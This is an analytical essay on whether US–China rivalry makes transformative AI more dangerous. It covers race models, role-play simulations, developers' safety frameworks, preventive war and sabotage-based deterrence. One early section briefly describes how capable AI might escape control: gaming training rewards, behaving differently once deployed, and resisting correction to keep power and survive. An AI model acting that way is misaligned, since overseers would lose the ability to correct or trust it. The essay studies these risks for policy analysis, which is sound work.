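# Geopolitical fragmentation and transformative AI: does rivalry raise the danger, or can a shared threat unite states?

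## The two claims and the ideas needed to judge them

Geopolitical fragmentation is the division of states into rival blocs that share weaker institutions, trade less key technology and trust each other less. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economies and military power as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Some scholars of international relations and AI governance argue that fragmentation makes transformative AI more dangerous, because rival states, above all the United States and China, will rush to build it and neglect safety. Others argue that transformative AI threatens all states alike and could therefore unite rivals, as some earlier dangers did.

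The first view, the racing claim, is that rivalry raises the danger. An AI race is competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that such a race exposes a state to three risks: losing, provoking a war, and building something that nobody can control. Building powerful AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so the least careful developer has an advantage. Rivals also keep more secrets and find it harder to work together on safety research. In its strongest form, the racing claim does not depend on any government being reckless. A responsible government has a reason to cut corners if it expects a careless rival to win otherwise. Formal models of races describe this mechanism precisely.

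The opposing view, the shared-threat claim, also starts from self-interest. A shared threat is a danger that would harm rival states alike, whichever of them caused it. A government that expects a runaway AI system to ruin it along with its enemies benefits when those enemies are careful, even if it neither likes nor trusts them. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, offers evidence that governments have begun to think this way. South Korean law and a Chinese standards framework both single out AI systems trained with about 10²⁶ computing operations. American, Chinese and European measures all favour testing the strongest models for dangerous abilities before release. These similarities are decent evidence of common worries but weaker evidence of cooperation,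 since each government adopted its rules at home and gave up nothing to a rival.

Both claims can be true at once, since rivalry may raise the danger while the danger weakens rivalry. The outcome then depends on which effect is stronger and which comes first. Fear can restrain a race only if governments feel it before the damage is irreversible. But the abilities that make an AI system frightening also make it valuable, so progress can increase the incentive to build it as fast as it increases the fear. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, September 2026) described the United States and China as racing to build stronger models even while voicing concern about them. That is consistent with both claims being true and rivalry having the stronger effect for now.

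### Which dangers do rivals share?

Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. This could happen without malice. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Developers also can't tell from good behaviour in training why a system behaves well, so it may act differently in use. Rendall and colleagues add that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals has a reason to resist correction. People could lose control suddenly, or gradually as they hand over one economic and political function after another.

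The likelihood of this is still disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. This uncertainty matters politically because ministers will not negotiate over a danger they regard as science fiction.

Loss of control is the clearest case of a shared threat, because the harm would fall on everyone. A state that stayed out of the race would have no protection from it, and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence.

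In misuse by criminals or terrorists, unlike loss of control, the AI does what its user wants. The standard example is a model that helps a small group design a new pathogen. Infections cross borders, so an outbreak would harm both the United States and China. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Misuse is a little less certain than loss of control to threaten both countries, because a government might tolerate hackers who attacked only its rival. But no state can count on armed groups or stolen tools to stay confined to one target.

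A rival's victory is a disaster for one side and a success for the other, even if both sides share other fears. States worry about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival rather than in absolute terms. The winner's advantage is a useful measure of the stakes. It is how much better off a state is if it wins the race than if it loses, assuming no catastrophe occurs. If this advantage is small, the race resembles ordinary trade competition, but if it is enormous, losing may look nearly as bad as loss of control.

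Writers on AI risk do not always distinguish between these dangers. The piece that GCSP republished lists four risks that it presents as beyond dispute: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that escape their operators. As evidence on cyberattacks, it reports that hostile states already use frontier models to automate them. A government that does this is seeking an advantage over its rivals, so it does not share its victims' interest in stopping the attacks. The same is true of a government that uses AI for mass persuasion. Of the four risks, only terrorists' use of biological and chemical weapons and the escape of autonomous systems clearly fit the definition of a shared threat.

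Which danger a government sees in AI depends on what it believes about the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the "dominance" doctrine expect that whichever state builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could easily neutralise every opponent's defences. They reason that AI will take over AI research, so even a small lead would keep growing. Adherents of the "extinction" doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect humanity to lose control of it. Adherents of the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to automate a great deal of work without overturning the balance of power or threatening human survival.

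The dominance and extinction doctrines thus differ only on whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep it under control. A government will see superintelligence as a prize if it thinks they could, and as a shared threat if it thinks they couldn't. Under the replacement doctrine, both the prize and the threat are smaller, which makes the racing claim and the shared-threat claim much weaker.

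### Two games

We can state the disagreement compactly using game theory. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose either to race or to hold back, which means developing AI slowly enough to be careful. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B, where higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other holds back:

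| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Both racing is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

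The trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, differs in one respect. Each side now likes mutual restraint best:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The second name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one can run off after a rabbit. The game has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. Both states prefer the first, but a state that expects its rival to race does better to race as well.

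How much A must trust B before holding back depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = ½, so A holds back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If being the only one to hold back is disastrous, with a payoff of −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to ⅞. Both states still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each will race if it thinks the chance of the other racing is above one in eight.

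In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) thought that this fear of cooperating while the other side does not was what most strongly drives states apart. States that can survive being cheated have time to wait and see what the other side does. He gave the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Believers in the dominance doctrine are in the same position as the supporters, so a payoff of −5 may understate the loss they expect from being cheated.

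Anything that makes winning alone worth less than mutual restraint turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The shared-threat claim is that fear of losing control does this. Even if the claim is right, that fear would do less to secure restraint than its supporters sometimes suggest, because a trust dilemma still has an equilibrium in which everyone races. To reach the better equilibrium, in which both hold back, each state needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, provides one. An incident channel, a direct line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, may help more modestly by showing each side that the other will report bad news.

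Repetition can also make cooperation rational. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, racing is the only rational choice, but Jervis notes that this no longer holds if the players expect to meet again indefinitely, since each can then reward the other's cooperation by cooperating in return. This remedy may not suit AI. Trade disputes and ordinary arms programmes recur year after year, whereas a race whose winner gains lasting dominance has a last round, and a state that expects one has little reason to build a reputation beforehand.

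### The security dilemma

Games with fixed payoffs leave out the security dilemma, which Jervis considered central to international politics. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also seize German colonies and trade, whatever the British intended. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Where defence does, states can make themselves safer without gravely endangering anyone. AI looks troublesome on the first point, since a model that finds the holes in a country's own networks can find them in a rival's. Jervis also warned against seeing the dilemma everywhere. In the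 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy, and their restraint towards an actual aggressor helped to destroy Europe. The security dilemma explains why states that want only safety may still arm against each other, but a government can never be sure that its rival is such a state.

### Who leads in late 2026

American companies lead in AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), written at the end of November, described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index of capability, found in data running to December 2025 that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023. The size of their lead is less certain. In the same data, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average,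 but the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind.

Then in July the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one prominent ranking, at 40 percent lower cost. But Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship the month before, so the result showed a narrower gap rather than parity. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its parameters and run it. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it likely the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country.

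Estimates from autumn 2026 disagree on whether China is catching up with the United States in AI. In October, the state-run China Daily (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, caused partly by American export controls.

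These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can correspond to a long time. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, about 6 percent below the 154 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Yet OpenAI's o3 had beaten DeepSeek's score in April, more than seven months earlier. The estimated lag also depends on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, notes that matching the trailing model to the nearest leading model above or below it will over- or underestimate the delay. Scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, though these can hide a sudden jump like Kimi's. For open-weight models in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Roughly four to nine months seems a fair estimate overall. That would give a leader little time to use for safety work,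 and it would still alarm a follower who believes that months could be decisive.

The two industries are also structured differently. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Meituan, a food-delivery firm. Any agreement to hold back AI development would have to bind all of them, so it would be harder to verify than if each country had a single leading company.

Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a Sino-American war. The dependence is not absolute, since Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. Still, it is a concern because, as Jervis observed, states that are not self-sufficient often try to control resources beyond their borders, even when they are otherwise content with the status quo.

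## How competition leads developers to take less care

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the mechanism behind the racing claim in a simple mathematical model.

### The Armstrong model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

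Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the same as the winner's advantage, which is how much more a team gets from its own success than from a rival's.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader has 0.8 and the laggard 0.6, and that enmity is ½, meaning each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own. If the leader took every precaution, the laggard could win by setting its own safety level just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the laggard, against 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to stay ahead, and safety falls step by step until the leader reaches 0.4. To win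 from there, the laggard would have to go below 0.2, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (half of 0.4). The leader then wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Both teams would have done better if the laggard had let the leader take every precaution. The leader would have got 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.2.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is enmity. Here the lead is 0.2 and enmity is ½, so the safety level is 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level halves to 0.2 and the chance of disaster becomes 80 percent. With enmity still at ½, a lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe.

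At the other extreme, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose all *n* teams have the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now riskier by *ε*, which gives it an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

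In the intermediate case, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. These are the formulas for all three:

| What teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Only their own | x/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1 | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

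Safety can't exceed 1, so a team takes every precaution wherever the middle column gives more than that. The quantity *μ* measures how much ability counts compared with haste. At *μ* = 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by dropping every precaution while the other takes them all. Putting *μ* = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
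|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | ½ | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every column. More teams usually raise it too, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. With enmity at ½, five teams are safer than two once *μ* exceeds about 3.8.

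Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would decide the race. Whether it's more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other parameters. With two teams, enmity at 1 and *μ* raised to 2, the risk is 33 percent if capabilities are private and 42 percent if they are public. Private capabilities lead to disaster mainly when all the teams are weak, which is unlikely, while public ones lead to disaster whenever the top two teams are close.

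At low enmity the order can reverse, as the first row of the table shows. A team that can't see its rivals' capabilities has to worry, even when it hardly minds losing, that extra precautions will let a weaker but less careful team win. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster under private information approaches one in three as enmity approaches zero, while with public capabilities the risk disappears. Friendly rivals therefore have good reason to show each other how capable they are.

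The model is useful for showing which way the risk moves and why, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, and that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit. The teams also have no way to agree to stop, an option that a 2026 model of a moratorium adds.

### When a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their version, which has two states, a higher score only makes victory more likely:

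Probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × (A's score − B's score)))

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives A a 52 percent chance of winning, so cutting corners barely improves A's odds. If *m* is 6, the same lead gives 65 percent, and if *m* is 50, it gives 99 percent. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Under most assumptions, more decisive races are more dangerous. Making capabilities public can reveal a wide gap, in which case the laggard gives up and the pressure on both sides eases, or a narrow one, in which case both take less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness (*m*) passes 6, and more dangerous after that. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that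 states do best when they don't even know their own capability. Governments can hardly arrange that, but they can choose between secrecy and disclosure, and the newer model supports disclosure much more strongly than the earlier one did.

The historical support for this is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of public or private information and a wide or narrow gap. Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s, in which the US Air Force believed Soviet boasts and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Most of the build-up came after Washington discovered its mistake, so something other than poor information must have kept the race going.

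They also considered what happens if the loser's work can cause a disaster too, for instance because each side runs dangerous tests. Risk then rises, because a state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and is still exposed to its rival's carelessness. This version suits AI better than the original if models can do serious damage while their developers are still testing them.

A wide gap between competitors can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technologies, a moderately hostile laggard will not deploy such a technology unless it catches up. But in an earlier model that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. China is perhaps four to nine months behind the frontier, and that gap could either discourage it from taking risks or give it a reason to take them.

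### What fragmentation changes in the models

Fragmentation leads developers to take less care mostly by increasing enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity comes from both existing hostility and the size of the prize. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The prize matters too, because no state would take great risks to build a slightly better tank first, even against a bitter enemy. Division into blocs increases hostility but doesn't enlarge the prize, which depends on what the technology can do. The two sources also reinforce each other, because a decisive weapon is much less alarming in the hands of an ally.

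The table above gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, raising enmity from ½ to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. That is a large increase, but the risk is already considerable when enmity is ½.

Fragmentation also leaves rivals knowing less, since hostile states are more secretive. Both models imply that this secrecy could reduce or increase the danger. Believers in the dominance doctrine think enmity and decisiveness are both high, in which case secrecy may be safer. Under the replacement doctrine the race is less decisive, and secrecy does harm. Division can also increase the number of separate teams by ruling out joint projects.

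It does not affect the two parameters that describe the technology: *μ*, how much ability counts compared with haste, and *m*, how reliably a small lead brings victory. No treaty or summit can change either one. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that the best anyone can do about *μ* is to steer research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

Political systems may also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to care more about avoiding a disaster than autocracies do, and in their model a state that cares less makes its opponent less careful too. A democracy racing an autocracy therefore takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. The mathematics is sound, but the assumption about autocracies is doubtful for AI. People role-playing a race between the United States and China also did not behave that way.

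### People playing the race

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In the standard design, two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort. The teams commit to their moves at the same time and may keep them secret. Research moves them up a tree of technologies to "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, and the odds depend on earlier safety work.

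The companies in the games almost always raced when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research effort into capabilities and hurried to add safety work at the end. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it would rather wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever chose to wait.

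Agreements to slow down were rare. When players did reach one, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and at least one party with substantial research capacity usually defected. In the games that went well, states had usually coordinated or players had paused before the last stage of the technology, though the facilitators thought such caution less realistic.

Players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. Those representing companies were the most irresponsible, especially near the end. This is weak evidence of how China's government would behave, because most of the players came from Europe and the United States, but it does show that these players raced even without a reckless autocracy in the game.

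The game's design makes races likely. Its designers gave each team victory conditions and wrote rules under which companies would race ahead unless governments intervened early. They also deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected in reality. A player about to win on the final turn has no later turns to consider, whereas a real government would have to live with the consequences of its choice.

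The records are also incomplete. Facilitators filled in the standard report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the findings come from the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. The authors acknowledge most of this. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which introduced the first version of the game, presented it as a way to explore plausible futures and educate people. The game suits those purposes much better than it suits measuring how likely any outcome is.

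Even so, the players' refusal to delay is striking because they were unusually worried about AI. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Any bias from their background should have made them more willing to wait. The game shows that informed people can persuade themselves to deploy a system they believe is dangerous. Nobody ran a version without national division, so we can't tell how much that division contributed.

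### Competitors in the safety rules

Better evidence comes from the companies' own rules. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that says which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they will then apply. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 13 frameworks that existed in October 2025. In at least six of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon explicitly or implicitly judged their own risks against those of rival models.

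In April 2025, OpenAI made one of the clearest statements of how competition could change a developer's safety requirements. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's own conditions required it to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

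Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still allowed itself to match the weaker security of comparable public models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, permitted such loosening only in an extreme emergency, but the company broadened the exception a year later.

Some companies' safety rules include clauses that let them relax safeguards if a dangerous model is already available without any. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on a second model would then protect nobody. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. A company can't easily tell how capable a rival's model is or what protections it has, so it may relax its own rules by mistake. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe product adds to the damage. And a single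 careless developer could trigger several of these clauses at once.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival doesn't stop both companies from taking fewer precautions. In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, the leader also takes more precautions than the laggard, and the outcome can still be terrible.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument, made by one of the competitors, is very close to that of the Armstrong model.

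The policy replaces the old promise with conditional ones. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a good case for their own safety, it will delay until it can do the same. These commitments make sense in a trust dilemma because they promise restraint in return for restraint. But neither applies to a close race against at least one careless rival, where models of such races predict the greatest danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

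These documents show what companies expect to do under pressure, but they are not evidence that safeguards have become weaker. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* noted that the company was not lowering any of its existing protections. Companies also have an interest in blaming competitors for a change that suits them anyway. Still, giving up the pause promise was a real change, which Anthropic attributed to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

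Some evidence from 2026, however, suggests that a leading company will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, even in the middle of a race. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI also says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Safety measures can also pay for themselves, as Williams and colleagues point out, by attracting customers and talented staff and by limiting the damage to a company's reputation after an accident. The Armstrong model leaves out these benefits, so it probably overstates how much competition reduces safety. But when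 OpenAI announced its pause, it also called for shared rules, arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

### Would companies race without rival states?

The teams in the Armstrong model need not belong to different countries, because profit and prestige are enough to make enmity positive. The clauses in the safety frameworks generally refer to other developers, wherever they are, and the three companies at the frontier are all American. An American company that worries about a competitor a few weeks behind it is probably thinking of another American company. Commercial rivalry inside one country would therefore produce much of the same pressure even if, as some scholars argue, the United States and China are not really racing.

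Rivalry between states differs from competition between companies in two ways. A company that loses may still have a good business, while a government may fear that losing would threaten its independence, so enmity between states can be much higher. Also, a government can impose the same rules on all the companies in its country, but rival states have no higher authority that can do this for them.

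An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of rivalry combine. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, a Chinese company has 0.6, everyone knows this, and enmity is ½ throughout. The leader is only 0.05 ahead of its nearest rival, so its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. The Chinese company does not affect this result because it is too far behind to win even without precautions.

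Now suppose that American law holds both American companies to the same safety level. The Chinese company is then the rival that matters, and the law can require a level of up to 0.4 before that company gains by trying to overtake them. At 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If the Chinese company regards an American victory as no better than a disaster, the law can require only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. A rule that also bound the Chinese company could require complete safety from all three.

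## How an AI race could lead to war

In the race models, a state that falls behind can only cut corners or give up, but a real government could also attack. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways an AI race could end in war. One side may fear a sudden loss of power, or both may misjudge who is stronger. Commanders may have too little time to think in a crisis, and chips may make the dispute over Taiwan harder to contain. Some of these routes depend more on hostility between blocs than others.

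### Attacking before the balance shifts

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Such wars can happen even when both sides know all the facts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 to each. Today each would win a war with probability ½, and each would suffer losses worth 10 from the fighting. War therefore has an expected value of 40 for each state (½ × 100 − 10), so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

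But A is about to build a superintelligence that would raise its chance of winning to 95 percent. Fighting would then be worth −5 to B, so A could take everything without B fighting back. A would happily promise B a share of 45 in return for peace today, but nothing would hold A to that promise later, so B does better to fight now.

B has less reason to attack if it is unsure that A will gain this advantage and use it. Let *q* be B's estimate of the probability that A will do both. If B otherwise keeps 50, waiting is worth 50(1 − *q*), and B attacks only if *q* is above 0.2. If the damage from war is 40 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 0.8, and if the damage is more than 50, B never attacks. The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost anything two states could dispute. This is the main reason to doubt that anyone would start one over AI. But a government that expects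 its rival to destroy it may value waiting at much less than zero.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the term "trampling" for this last fear, that the United States would use its AI to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will ever give one state so much power, but a rival that believed it would might still attack. An American promise of restraint would be hard to believe. Breaking a promise normally damages a government's reputation, but that damage is small compared with the benefit of lasting dominance, and voters may not punish a president for deceiving an enemy. Even a sincere government can't guarantee that its successors will keep the promise. Having private companies build the technology wouldn't reassure rivals much either. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension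 of American state power.

They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what AI can do or what Washington wants. American restraint then doesn't have to be fully convincing, as long as it brings *q* below the point at which war looks better and keeps it there until the rival expects to catch up.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks) might provoke a preventive attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they considered: what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest when leaders expect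 AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These are roughly the beliefs of the dominance doctrine.

Burdette and Demelash concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The attacker could just as well be the state leading the race as the desperate laggard people usually picture.

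*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the US government to rehearse when and how it might act to keep China from building AGI. Stokes wants officials to consider even strikes on Chinese data centres. His advice is not government policy, but data centres are no longer unthinkable targets, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

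Rendall and colleagues see reasons why a preventive war might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and both leading states have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might still take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

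Because governments doubt that superintelligence is near, they have less reason to attack each other over it for now, but they also don't negotiate about loss of control. Convincing them that it is near would give them both a reason to cooperate and a reason to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing on the grounds that, if superintelligence would be as decisive as supporters of a race suppose, racing to build it also makes war between great powers more likely.

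### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope the threat of attack can keep the peace. Their scheme, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. No state would try, because each would know this.

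The means range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that this kind of deterrence, if it worked, would slow both sides down, unlike a race, which speeds them up.

For MAIM to work, the United States and China would each have to see into the other's projects well enough to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary new model, early enough to stop it, and have some way of doing so. Each would also have to believe that the other could and would do the same. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that stability depends on both sides being able to see and sabotage each other's projects well enough. Nobody knows how much warning there would be. If AI took over AI research, the time between the first clear sign and a decisive lead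 could be short.

China could probably learn a good deal about American AI projects. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that the projects will be secure enough to prevent this. But influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence might therefore see everything an American project does and still not recognise it as a bid for dominance.

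*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists past examples of sabotage: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These are poor precedents for a mutual threat because in each case only one side sabotaged the other, and the operations against North Korea did not stop it from building a bomb.

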